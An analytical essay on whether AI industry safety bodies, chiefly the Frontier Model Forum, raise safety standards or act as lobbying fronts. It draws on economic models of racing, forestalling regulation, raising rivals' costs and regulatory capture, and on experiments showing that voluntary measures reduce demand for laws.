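# Do AI Industry Safety Bodies Raise Safety Standards or Serve as Lobbying Fronts?

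## The bodies, the two claims and what would count as evidence

An industry safety body is an organisation that competing companies fund and run, and whose stated purpose is safety in their field. Chemical manufacturers, nuclear plant operators and American stockbrokers have had such bodies for decades. The main one in artificial intelligence is the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. All six are frontier developers, meaning companies that build AI models that are among the most capable at the time. The Forum deals mostly with the most serious threats that such models might make easier to carry out, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

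Supporters of the Forum say it spreads careful practices among rivals who would otherwise keep their methods to themselves, and gives governments technical knowledge they lack. Critics think it helps the companies look responsible while they shape the rules that will bind them. The same disagreement now extends to a planned safety-focused standards body. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies intend to set it up without government oversight.

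### The Frontier Model Forum

The timing of the founding is consistent with both accounts. CNN reported it as a sign that developers were gathering around voluntary guardrails ahead of an expected push for binding legislation by American and European lawmakers that autumn. The announcement came a day after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned US lawmakers that within two to three years AI could help malicious actors build biological weapons that they did not yet know how to make. A company would have wanted a joint forum quickly if it believed him, or if it wanted a say in the legislation before drafting began.

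In US tax law the Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, or business league, a category that also includes chambers of commerce. A business league exists to advance its members' common interests, and it may lobby without the limits that apply to charities. The Forum, however, says that it provides public benefits related to AI safety and security and "does not engage in lobbying". Member companies fund it through fees. Each voting member may also appoint one director, according to the Forum's first tax return, available on Siviq, a website that publishes non-profit filings.

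The Frontier Model Forum is a small organisation. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives operating revenue of $2 million for fiscal 2024 and $3 million for fiscal 2025. Four of the six directors it lists clearly work on policy or external affairs: Anthropic's head of global affairs, Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs, Meta's director of AI policy and governance, and OpenAI's head of national security policy. Microsoft sent its chief responsible AI officer. Critics can fairly cite that list as evidence of lobbying, but it is weak evidence because a company's policy staff often also help to write its safety rules.

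The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists capability, safety and financial requirements for joining. To meet the capability requirement, a firm must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide deployment for at least 12 months. The threshold therefore rises as better models come into wide deployment, with a lag of about a year.

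On safety, the firm must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to the public, publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, show that its internal reviews can delay or suspend a release, and support outside research, including third-party evaluations. It must also promise at least three years of financial support. The published criteria include no penalty for a member that later fails to meet them.

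The Forum's capability test used to be narrower. The founders' joint announcement, available in America's Newspapers' *Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launch Frontier Model Forum*, required a frontier model to exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, that would have let in very few companies at any one time. The Forum says it deliberately loosened the definition to admit more firms with something to contribute, which counts a little against the idea that it is a closed club. Still, in July 2026 TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* described Elon Musk's xAI as the only major frontier lab outside the Forum. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, Chinese developers that the same article describes as closing in on the frontier, are not members either.

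### Two claims about one organisation

A developer that discovers a trick to make its model ignore its safeguards has no commercial reason to warn anyone, even though the trick may well work on rival models too. The Forum's supporters think it can help fill gaps like this. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. The Forum has also published technical reports on how to test for dangerous capabilities and bring in outside assessors, which a company with a small safety staff could use instead of inventing its own methods.

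The Frontier Model Forum supports a $12 million AI Safety Fund, paid for by its four founding companies and philanthropists. One grantee, the biosecurity group SecureBio, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measure how well a model can troubleshoot practical work with viruses. Companies, regulators and academics can all use it. Careful firms have a selfish reason to bring the others up to standard, because a disaster caused by one careless developer would bring public anger and emergency legislation on all of them.

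Most of that comes from the Forum's own annual report, which is good evidence of what the Forum produced. The report contains no example of a company that delayed a release or changed a safeguard because of the Forum.

The strongest version of the critics' claim allows that everyone involved is honest. Every member has a seat on the board and pays part of the budget, so the Forum is unlikely to recommend anything that a member strongly opposes, and its best practices will tend to settle near what the members already do. Officials who need a technical standard quickly then find one ready-made. The resulting law requires members to do what they already do, while smaller or newer firms have to pay to comply. The mere existence of a safety body also gives legislators a reason to wait, an effect economists call forestalling, in which voluntary measures make a binding law less likely.

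Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, also warned about proposals for company-led standards. According to TechCentral, he said a process confined to the companies would solve their problems while letting governments appear to be acting. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, was harsher. He accused the American AI giants of seeking a monopoly under cover of safety, according to *回应安全担忧 AI巨头推动设立自律监管机构* (September 2026), a report in Lianhe Zaobao, Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper. Gomez competes with these companies, which is a reason to discount his accusation somewhat, but it also puts him in a good position to notice such behaviour.

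A single document can support both claims, though people often argue as if one had to be false. In May 2025 the Forum published a brief on what it called an emerging industry consensus about a core biosafety threshold, the point at which a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. If a laggard (a frontier developer whose safety practice is well behind that of the leading firms) adopts the threshold, the Forum has raised standards. If a legislature copies the threshold into law, the Forum's members have obtained a rule that they wrote and already meet. Both could happen in the same year, whether or not the Forum was sincere.

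### Lobbying and policy influence

The Forum's statement that it does not lobby may be accurate without rebutting most of the critics' case, depending largely on what counts as lobbying.

Registered lobbying is contact with officials that a lobbying law requires people to disclose. The main federal statute in the United States, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, does not count testimony before a committee of Congress or comments filed in a public proceeding as lobbying contacts. Policy influence is much wider and covers any attempt to shape rules, including consultation responses, testimony and technical advice that no lobbying law covers. An organisation can therefore have a great deal of policy influence without doing any registered lobbying.

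On the day the Forum launched, Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard's Kennedy School who has written a book on lobbying, used the word "lobbying" in the wide sense. Confino's (2023) *Fortune* report, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, quotes him as saying that any organisation's attempt to influence policymaking can count as lobbying, and that people who visit a policymaker on a company's behalf are there to represent its shareholders' interests. Fagan did not think legislators should therefore refuse to hear from companies. He argued that companies know how their algorithms work and what data went into them, and that regulators will always be behind but have the power to make the rules. He expected lawmakers to treat the Forum cautiously but still make use of it.

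Fagan also put the burden of preventing undue influence on policymakers rather than companies. That is reasonable as a description of how lobbying works, but if officials will always know less than the companies, as he also suggested, they are poorly placed to notice when technical advice favours the companies giving it. He was speaking from general experience, before the Forum had done anything, so his remarks are a guide to what to look for but not evidence about its conduct.

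By June 2026 there was some conduct to examine. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified on AI and cybersecurity before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. In his written testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), he cites the Forum's policy against lobbying and promises to refrain from "advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures". He then sets out priorities, saying that policymakers should strengthen the existing channels through which companies share information with government rather than create entirely new ones. He says companies need clear guidance on what they may tell one another under antitrust and export control law, and on when information they volunteer to an agency might become public. He also calls for a parallel effort against industrial-scale "adversarial distillation", the practice of training a new model on the outputs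 of a stronger one without its owner's permission.

Meserole's testimony was not lobbying under US law, but it was plainly policy influence under the wider definition. He kept his word in that he endorsed no bill. All of those priorities would also suit the Forum's members, who already use the existing channels, run the antitrust risk when they talk to each other, and own the models that distillers copy. A disinterested expert might well have given the same advice. We cannot tell from the testimony alone whether the advice was meant to serve the members, so a count of registered lobbying contacts will always be a poor measure of whether the critics are right. The Forum's first tax return, which covers July 2023 to June 2024, reports in-house lobbying spending of $2,000 or less. The spending could have been zero, and it could have been low because the organisation had barely started hiring.

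### The safety floor

"Raising standards" is also ambiguous, because it could mean raising the average or raising the floor. Suppose an assessor scores how carefully five frontier developers test and protect their models, and gives them 9, 8, 7, 3 and 1 out of ten. The average is 5.6, and the safety floor, the standard of care met by the least careful firm that matters, is 1.

Suppose a safety body helps the best firms learn from one another, and the scores become 10, 10, 9, 3 and 1. The average rises to 6.6, and the body could truthfully describe a year of progress in its annual report, but the floor is still 1. If the scores were instead 7, 7, 7, 5 and 5, the average would be only 6.2, but the floor would have risen to 5.

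For the hazards that the Forum concentrates on, the weakest safeguards in the industry probably matter more than the average. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will give it. Meserole's worry about distillation is a version of the same problem, because the copied model inherits much of the original's ability but none of its safeguards. If its makers release it openly, anyone can use it without restriction, however careful the original developer was.

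The average still matters. Scores of 7, 7, 7, 5 and 5 mean that the most careful firms have become less careful, and if one of them also has the most capable model, that could be a bad trade. For everyday harms, the practices of the companies with the most users matter more than those of the worst firm. The words "that matters" in the definition exclude companies whose models are too weak to do serious damage. As capabilities spread, more companies come to matter, and the floor can drop even if no existing firm changes its behaviour.

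The Forum admits only firms that already have a published safety policy and a review process that can stop a release, so the firms at 3 and 1 are the least likely to be members. It can still affect them if they read its reports or if governments turn its recommendations into law, but it cannot compel them itself.

### Three questions for the evidence

Judging a body's effect requires estimating what its members would have done without it. If a member's score rises from 7 to 9 in the two years after it joins, but a comparable non-member's score rises by the same two points, the body may have added nothing. Both firms might have been reacting to new research, a frightening incident or pressure from governments. The Forum writes that it played a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks, the published policies in which a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what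 it does when a model has them. But at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies, including some that never joined the Forum, promised governments that they would publish such policies, so the fact that a member has one does not by itself show that the Forum made a difference.

Without the body, there might have been a law. If voluntary practice raises the floor from 1 to 3 where a statute would have raised it to 5, the body has done harm even though every score went up. Critics who say these bodies forestall regulation are comparing them with a law, while supporters usually compare them with nothing at all. Nobody can observe either alternative directly, and estimates of the body's effect depend on how likely the law was.

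Members of a safety body may be more careful than non-members simply because careful firms were the ones that joined. If the firms scoring 9, 8 and 7 in the original set of five formed a club, members would average 8 and outsiders 2 before the club had held a meeting. Researchers call this kind of pre-existing difference, which membership did not cause, a selection effect. It is a particular problem for the Forum, because the admission criteria require a track record of safety, and it affects any comparison of members with a firm such as xAI. Better evidence would follow the same firm before and after it joined, or look at firms that joined for reasons unrelated to how careful they were.

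*Would the rules the body seeks cost its own members anything?* A requirement to publish a safety policy costs nothing extra to a company that has already published one. A rule that let outside inspectors delay a profitable release would cost the company a good deal, so support for it is harder to attribute to self-interest. Even so, large firms sometimes back an expensive rule as an entry barrier, because they can bear the cost and new or smaller rivals cannot.

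This last question is about motive more than results, and the two do not always match. Suppose a law requires the five firms in the earlier example to score at least 5, which the three leaders already exceed. The firm at 3 improves to 5, and the firm at 1 cannot afford to comply and closes. The lowest score has risen from 1 to 5 at no cost to the firms that asked for the law, and they have one fewer competitor.

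## What economic models predict when firms write their own rules

A company can profit from a safety rule that is expensive to follow if its rivals must follow it too. Economists have studied this for decades, mostly in polluting industries and licensed professions. Their models are useful for thinking about AI companies because the assumptions are explicit, so readers can see which ones fit frontier developers badly.

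### A race that careful firms lose

Suppose two companies are each about to release a new model, and each can either spend some months testing it carefully or release it fast. If both test carefully, they earn 6 each. If both release fast, they split the same market but have more accidents and angrier customers, so they earn 3 each. If only one releases fast, it reaches customers first and earns 8, while the careful company earns 1.

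| What a company earns | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 6 | 1 |
| Company is fast | 8 | 3 |

A company earns 2 more by rushing than by being careful, whatever its rival does: 8 instead of 6 against a careful rival, and 3 instead of 1 against a fast one. So both companies rush and earn 3, although each would earn 6 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if both chief executives sincerely want to test, because each may know that a company that waits alone would lose the market to the other.

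If the two companies found a safety body whose rules require careful testing, a member that secretly rushes still gains 2, so it will keep its promise only if the chance of detection times the penalty is at least 2. If the body catches one cheat in four, the penalty has to be at least 8, which is everything a cheat earns against an honest rival. If it catches one in ten, the penalty has to be at least 20. A voluntary body will struggle to impose penalties that large, because a member can resign instead of accepting the penalty. The body can take away at most the value of membership, and the Forum's published criteria do not list loss of membership as a penalty.

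That arithmetic assumes a single race, but companies release models repeatedly, and a company that discovers its rival cheating can start rushing too. A company that cheats then gains 2 in the current round and loses 3 in every later one, because both companies earn 3 instead of 6. In this version, honesty is the better choice for any company that values the next round at least 40% as much as the current one. The body can sustain honesty without fines if it makes sure that members quickly find out what the others are doing, which an organisation for sharing information could plausibly manage. The argument fails if executives believe that the next release or two will settle who dominates the market, since there would be few later rounds in which to punish cheating.

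Gehrig and Jost (1995), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation*, modelled sellers whose buyers learn a product's quality only by using it. These sellers have more reason to form a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members, when monitoring is cheap and the members are few. The Forum has only six members, but monitoring them would probably be expensive because the behaviour that matters is how a company tested a model in private.

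Gehrig and Jost also show that if the government knows as much as the market does, a statute can always achieve whatever self-regulation does. The economic case for leaving rules to companies therefore depends on companies knowing something that officials do not. The Forum's supporters credit it with passing technical knowledge to governments, but doing so weakens the case for voluntary rules in place of a law.

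A fast outsider gives members a strong reason to leave. A member facing one earns 1 if it keeps to the rules and 3 if it leaves and rushes. Raising the penalty does not help, because it no longer applies to a former member. Such a body holds together only while outsiders are slow or too weak to matter, and xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI are all outside the Forum.

A law would reach at least some of the outsiders. If the state fined any company that rushed, and the expected fine was at least 2, insiders and outsiders alike would be careful and earn 6. A sincere member therefore has a reason to ask for legislation even if it has no wish to hurt competitors, because it wants to be careful but would lose out by being careful alone. An American law could easily bind xAI, but it could not control how DeepSeek tests its models in China, only whether Americans may buy or use them.

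In this model, we can learn very little about a company's motives from its call for rules on its competitors, though critics often treat such a call as a sign of bad faith. A company hoping to earn 8 by moving fast while the law slows everyone else would ask for legislation in much the same words as an honest company. But an honest company can accept a law that binds it as tightly as its rivals, while a company seeking the 8 needs an exemption, a loophole or a standard it can meet without slowing down.

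### Forestalling a law

Industries also set up voluntary programmes to avoid having a law at all. Suppose a safety law would be worth 9 to the public, and winning it would take campaigners 4 in money, time and political favours. The public would gain 5 overall, so the campaign goes forward. If the industry first adopts voluntary measures worth 6, the law would add only 3, which is less than the 4 needed to win it, and the campaigners give up. The public gains 6 instead of 5, and the companies avoid a stricter law.

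Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, developed the reasoning behind this example. They treat a political campaign as something like a new firm that established firms want to keep out of their market. The established firms deter the campaign by making the campaigners better off, whereas they would usually deter a new competitor by making its prospects worse. Maxwell and colleagues also found that firms released smaller amounts of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation was higher, as measured by the growth in membership of conservation groups.

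Under these assumptions, the public cannot end up worse off. The law would leave the public with 5 after paying for it, so voluntary measures stop the campaign only if they are worth more than 5. Economists who have modelled this have mostly found that forestalling a law benefits the public, so critics of industry safety bodies, who tend to assume it is bad in itself, need to show which assumption fails.

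A fuller version is in Lyon and Maxwell (2000), *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2003. The game has three stages. Firms first decide how many of them will adopt a clean technology. A regulator sees the result and decides whether to propose a pollution tax, which Congress may or may not pass. If the tax fails, the regulator can offer a voluntary programme instead, which amounts to a small subsidy for firms that clean up. Firms in this model act only in their own interest, so they adopt the technology early only if doing so stops the tax proposal altogether. Half-measures would cost money and leave the threat in place. Lyon and Maxwell prove that when early adoption does stop the proposal, expected welfare is higher than if the industry had done nothing and the regulator had proposed its tax. They conclude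 that antitrust authorities should not interfere with business-led agreements of this kind. That gives some theoretical support to Meserole's request for clearer antitrust guidance, but the support is limited because no firm in the model has significant market power, while frontier AI has only a handful of leading companies.

In the model behind that proof, the more a tax would cost the industry, the more the industry resists it and the less likely it is to pass. The regulator anticipates this and proposes a tax below the damage that the pollution does. The proof therefore shows only that voluntary action is better than a law that the industry has already weakened and might still defeat. Voluntary action may not be better than the law the public would have got without that resistance.

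The invented example has the same weak point. Suppose the industry lobbies so hard that winning the law costs 8 instead of 4. The law is now worth only 1 to the public after costs, so voluntary measures worth slightly more than 1 are enough to end the campaign. Nobody has lied, and the public does slightly better than if it had fought for the law, but the lobbying has still left it nearly 4 worse off.

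Uncertainty about whether the campaign will succeed has a similar effect. If the campaign costs 4 and has a 60% chance of success, it is worth 0.6 × 9 − 4 = 1.4 when there are no voluntary measures. Measures worth 2.5 are now enough to stop it, because the law would add only 6.5, and 60% of that is 3.9, less than the campaign costs. If the chance of success is below about 44%, nobody campaigns even without voluntary measures. If success is certain and the campaign costs only 1, the companies would have to offer measures worth more than 8 to prevent it, and they might as well accept the law. Lyon and Maxwell find the same pattern when they vary the cost of proposing a tax. Companies take no voluntary action when a law is out of reach, do more as the threat grows, and abruptly stop when preventing the law becomes too expensive.

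If voluntary measures really were worth 6, most people should be content with them. But suppose the industry's measures are worth 1 and everyone believes they are worth 6. The campaigners still give up, and the public is left with 1 instead of 5. This can't happen in Lyon and Maxwell's model, because the regulator can see how many firms have adopted the clean technology. Real factories come fairly close to this. A programme that Congress created in 1986 made American companies report their toxic emissions, and the publicity was bad enough that Dow, DuPont and Monsanto began to cut them voluntarily. There is no comparable figure for how well an AI company has tested whether its model would help someone make a pathogen. Outsiders can count the frameworks, reports and pledges, but these are companies' own statements and don't measure how well the testing was done.

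Governments can also adopt voluntary programmes after a proposed law has failed for other reasons. Early in 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a tax on energy. According to a newspaper account that Lyon and Maxwell quote, manufacturers, oil companies and the US Chamber of Commerce provided most of the funding for an alliance of 1,400 lobbies against it, and the White House withdrew the plan. That October the administration published a climate plan that aimed to return greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000 through subsidies and voluntary programmes. The country missed the goal. The voluntary programmes did not prevent the tax, which had already been withdrawn, and companies joined them mainly for free technical help and good publicity. Anyone who blames the Forum for the absence of an AI law has to rule out the same sequence, in which the law failed for political reasons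 and the voluntary body came afterwards.

Lyon and Maxwell also warn governments about partnerships with industry. Companies will spend money to avoid a tax but not to avoid a subsidy, so an agency that offers help and publicity when it could have threatened a rule can get less voluntary effort than if it had offered nothing and left the threat of regulation in place.

### Costs that small rivals cannot bear

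In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a tax, unlike voluntary action, drives the weakest firms out of the industry. Companies that want fewer competitors would therefore prefer the law to voluntary action, which is what most people who talk about entry barriers suspect.

Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) explains why such a strategy would appeal to a large company. The traditional way to drive out a competitor is to sell below cost, which loses money immediately in the hope of higher prices later. If a company instead raises its rivals' costs, they cut their output at once, prices rise, and the company profits even if nobody leaves the market. It also does not need large cash reserves. They write that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while "being virtually costless to the predator".

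Salop and Scheffman's model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. Raising rivals' costs is profitable for the dominant firm if the market price rises by more than its own average cost. Suppose a rule adds $4 to small firms' cost per customer and $1 to the large firm's. If customers have few alternatives, the price might rise by $3, and the large firm makes an extra $2 per customer. If customers can easily do without the product, the price might rise by only 50 cents, and the large firm loses 50 cents per customer. People arguing about AI can easily forget this effect of demand, but free models that anyone can download limit how far prices can rise.

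AI safety rules mostly impose fixed costs. Writing a framework, hiring outside testers and running a security team cost roughly the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If these cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue and 25% at one with $200 million.

Unlike a cost per customer, a fixed cost gives the small company no reason to raise its prices or serve fewer people, so the large company gains only if the small one closes or never starts. Suppose the small company makes 30 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue. A fixed cost of $50 million a year cuts its profit from $60 million to $10 million, but it stays in business and the large company gains nothing. If it makes 20 cents, a $40 million profit becomes a $10 million loss, and it may well sell up. Many AI start-ups already lose money, so their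 survival depends on whether investors will put in another $50 million a year. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional literature on the strategy concentrated on variable costs, which grow with output. Critics who cite Salop and Scheffman against AI safety rules are therefore applying the idea somewhat outside the kind of cost it was mainly developed for.

Driving out a small rival may cost a large company more than it earns from doing so. If the small company closes and the large one picks up half of its customers, the large company gains $100 million in revenue. At a 40% profit margin, that is $40 million in extra profit, which is less than the $50 million it pays to comply. Excluding rivals makes sense if there are many of them, if one would have grown into a serious threat, or if the large company was going to spend the $50 million anyway. The last case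 is the obvious concern about the Forum's members, because even a small gain from excluding rivals would then be worthwhile.

A law can avoid shutting out start-ups by exempting small companies. If it applied only above $500 million in annual revenue, a company with $200 million would pay nothing. Companies just below the threshold would still have a reason not to grow. Suppose compliance costs $50 million a year and a company has a 20% profit margin. With revenue of $490 million, it makes $98 million. If it grows to $510 million, it makes $102 million before compliance and $52 million after, and it would need revenue of $740 million to make $98 million again. Some companies would avoid growing past the threshold, or would sell themselves to a larger competitor before they reached it. A law could reduce this effect by phasing in the duties, so it is more a drafting problem than an objection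 to the law.

A more serious problem with exempting firms by revenue, which the monopoly argument tends to leave out, is that revenue is a poor measure of danger. A company with few paying customers can release a very capable model for free and lower the minimum level of safety. A more generous exemption for small firms better answers the charge that the law favours large ones, but it does less about the hazard. A threshold based on what a model can do would handle the hazard better, but it would put the $50 million cost back on any small company that gets near the frontier.

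Another question is how high the standard should be, and whether companies would choose the right level. *The Costs and Benefits of Occupational Regulation* (Cox and Foster, 1990) explains that compulsory standards help buyers when they cannot judge quality, mistakes are expensive, and lawsuits, guarantees and reputation are too weak to keep sellers honest. The economist Hayne Leland modelled such a market in 1979. Buyers who cannot tell good sellers from bad will pay only for average quality, so the best sellers leave and the average falls. Suppose quality runs evenly from 0 to 1 and only sellers below 0.6 remain, for an average of 0.3. A licence that bars everyone below 0.2 raises the average to 0.4. Buyers will then pay more, which brings some of the good sellers back.

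If the minimum is set higher, though, the shortage of sellers starts to hurt buyers more than the extra quality helps them. Leland concluded that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high, because scarcity raises its members' pay. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, which works through his equations, the standard could be too high or too low. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger changed Leland's assumption about sellers' costs and found that several of Leland's other conclusions no longer held, including that some licensing is always desirable.

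Whether AI companies would set their own standard too high or too low depends largely on who benefits from higher quality. Patients pay for better doctors, so doctors profit from keeping out bad colleagues. Most of the people who would die in an engineered epidemic are not customers of the company whose model helped cause it, so they pay nothing for its safeguards. Companies writing their own standard therefore have little financial reason to make it demanding where strangers bear the risk. They could easily write one that is both too high and too low, requiring documents that a start-up cannot afford to produce but nothing that could stop a large company from releasing a model.

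### Capture

Theories of regulatory capture try to explain why companies would get the entry barriers and forestalling they might want from politics. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Industries get such rules through their own efforts, and they succeed because each company has much more at stake than each customer. Suppose a rule is worth $100 million a year to each of six companies and costs 100 million customers $10 each per year. The country loses $400 million a year. Each company would spend a few million dollars to get the rule, while few customers would give up an afternoon to save $10. Officials also hear from the companies every week, depend on them for information and may hope to work for them one day.

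Stigler's imbalance fits AI less well than it fits the licensing of barbers, for example, because organised groups care about AI safety and newspapers report on it. Bruce Yandle's essay *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) covers the case where such groups exist and the industry gains anyway. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, welcomed a day each week without legal competition. Politicians could use the Baptists' moral arguments to justify voting for a law that increased the bootleggers' profits.

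In the most obvious application to AI, safety campaigners are the Baptists and large developers are the bootleggers, which is close to the charge that Aidan Gomez of Cohere makes. Yandle's phrase leaves open whether the Baptists were right. If Sunday drinking did real harm, the ban may have been a good law that also enriched some criminals. The place to look for the bootleggers' influence is the ban's schedules, exemptions and definitions, because the Baptists care whether it passes but pay little attention to those details.

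Stigler's theory is also easy to apply to anything, since almost every rule benefits some company, but economists have occasionally found ways to test it. *What Is the Objective of Professional Licensing?* used data on American lawyers to separate two explanations for licensing, protecting the public from bad lawyers and keeping lawyers' salaries high. The results imply that licensing boards give lawyers' salaries a lot of weight relative to society's welfare. A similar study can't be done for AI, which has no long-established licence or good data on pay.

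In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), a book they edited, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set out what anyone alleging capture should have to show. Suppose a draft rule gives outside testers eight weeks with a new model before release. Companies object, and the final rule gives testers two weeks, which those companies already allow. To call this capture, a critic needs a defensible account of the public interest on which eight weeks was better. It isn't enough that campaigners preferred eight weeks, and if the testers had told officials that two weeks was sufficient, the same change would be an improvement. The critic must also show that the policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, which is easy in this case. Finally, the critic needs evidence that the companies sought the change and that their efforts plausibly caused it.

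Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where a rule is worse than it should be but better than nothing, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without the rule. The two-week testing rule is probably an example of weak capture, but it could become strong capture if a federal law adopted it and overrode a stricter state law, which is called federal preemption.

### How to tell them apart

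Innes and Sam (2008) give two of the reasons a polluter might cut emissions voluntarily: the cuts may deter campaigners from seeking tighter standards, or they may encourage tighter standards that raise rivals' costs. A company that wants no law and one that wants a strict law could therefore make the same cut, so the existence of a safety body cannot show which kind of company founded it. The companies' actions when circumstances change are better evidence of what they want.

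If firms do voluntary safety work to forestall legislation, that work should grow when a bill looks likely to pass and shrink soon after it dies. Neither the race nor the entry barrier gives a company a reason to cut its testing budget when a bill fails. This pattern would only be suggestive evidence, because a frightening incident can prompt both a bill and sincere safety work at the same time.

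Companies that want an entry barrier should dislike anything that makes compliance cheap for others, so a government offer to pay for small developers' safety tests would be a good way to identify them. A member that sincerely fears a fast, careless rival would welcome the offer, while a company that values the $50 million because others cannot afford it would find reasons to object. On this test, the Forum's free technical reports and its support for the fund behind the Virology Capabilities Test count in its favour.

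Of these models, only the racing model predicts that a member will become less careful because an outsider has pulled ahead. It also predicts that members will back some rules that cost them a lot of money, so long as the rules cover every company that matters. A company that wanted only to forestall a law would oppose those rules most strongly.

Evidence of capture appears in the text of rules, and only once officials have begun to write them. Researchers can look for it by comparing a rule's draft with its final version and reading the submissions that arrived in between. A change towards what the big companies already do, against the advice of independent testers, is hard to explain with the racing model, because a company trying to escape a race would gain nothing from a rule that lets everyone continue at the same speed.

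Some of what a safety body does will fit none of these. Lyon mentions in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* that pollution may be a symptom of waste, in which case cleaning up saves money. The Forum's information-sharing agreement could similarly benefit its members directly. A developer that reports one vulnerability and hears about three from its rivals gains even if no law is in prospect and no competitor is harmed.

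## Experiments and interviews on how industry shapes policy

In economists' account of forestalling, campaigners stop pushing for a law when voluntary measures make it not worth the effort. In practice, such measures could also make people want a law more, because a company that adopts a safety measure is admitting that there is a danger. Researchers can test which reaction is more common by telling only some people about a voluntary measure and then asking everyone what they want from the government.

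### Voluntary measures and the demand for a law

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental rules. Even relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

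The result for activists is the most surprising, because they already care about the issue and the forestalling model depends on them giving up. Malhotra and colleagues recruited them with help from Audubon, an American bird conservation society. The result for officials supports the critics' claim that a safety body gives policymakers a reason to wait. In a summary for Stanford's Graduate School of Business (2019), Malhotra describes the strategy as a signal to citizens, activists and politicians that firms are already dealing with the problem. He gives the example of circuit breakers, which halt trading on a stock exchange when prices move too fast and may help the industry avoid a tax.

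If the finding about industry-wide programmes carries over to AI, the Frontier Model Forum is only moderately good at forestalling regulation, because xAI and the leading Chinese developers are not members. Each new member would make it better at this. But recruiting developers with weaker safety practices is also how the Forum could do most to raise minimum safety standards, so its supporters would welcome the same expansion that would worry its critics.

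A questionnaire can't show how large the effect would be in a legislature. Participants give up nothing by saying they no longer want a strict law, and nobody argues with them. In a real dispute, campaigners would attack the voluntary measures as too weak, which should reduce the effect. But a real safety body has years to publicise its work, which could increase the effect.

### Small steps and bigger policies

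A cheap government measure might weaken support for an expensive one in the same way. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein tested this in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* because, they note, the economist Richard Thaler had pointed out in 2017 how little evidence there was for it. Their cheap measure was a nudge, a policy that steers people without forcing them, which would sign households up to a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The expensive measure was a carbon tax.

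In some of the experiments, half the participants could choose only whether to introduce the tax, while the other half could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In others, everyone considered both policies, but some people decided on the nudge first.

| Participants | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support for the tax with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|
| First sample | 70% | 55% |
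| Larger repeat | 72% | 63% |
| Larger repeat, tax described as painful | 46% | 38% |
| New sample, tax described as painful | 45% | 26% |
| General public, order of questions varied | 61% | 43% |
| Public policy graduates, order varied | 76% | 59% |
| Later sample, order varied | 70% | 60% |

Support for the tax fell every time, by between 8 and 19 percentage points. Three of the drops were not statistically significant at the 5% level, but the pooled drop was clearly different from zero. A nudge about retirement savings left support for the carbon tax unchanged at 44%, so reluctance to approve two policies at once does not explain the drops.

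Of the participants in these experiments, the public policy graduates were the most like legislators. More than half had held a job in which they influenced policy, yet the graduates' support for the tax still fell by 17 points when they considered the nudge first.

People in the first sample rated the nudge about as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. In the last experiment, Hagmann and colleagues told some participants how little the nudge would achieve. Of these participants, 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% of people who had considered the nudge first without that information. Support for the nudge itself barely changed. Telling people that the tax revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes worked just as well.

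The economic models had trouble with the case where voluntary measures achieve much less than people believe. These experiments suggest that people easily overestimate such measures and that honest information can correct this, though those who thought more highly of the nudge did not consistently turn against the tax more than others did. Correcting the mistake would be harder for AI, because outsiders have no comparable figure for what a safety framework achieves.

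The political scientist Seth Werfel ran another set of experiments, on how people's own actions affect their support for policy. He surveyed Japanese people after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, when the country was trying to save energy. Stanford News (2017) reports about 12,000 participants, and Scientific American more than 14,000. People who reported their own energy-saving actions became less supportive of a carbon tax, whatever their politics. Werfel attributes this to their feeling that they had done enough and that the government shouldn't make them do more. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support for national climate change policy* (2022) found a similar effect in farming after asking respondents to think about cheap ways to cut emissions.

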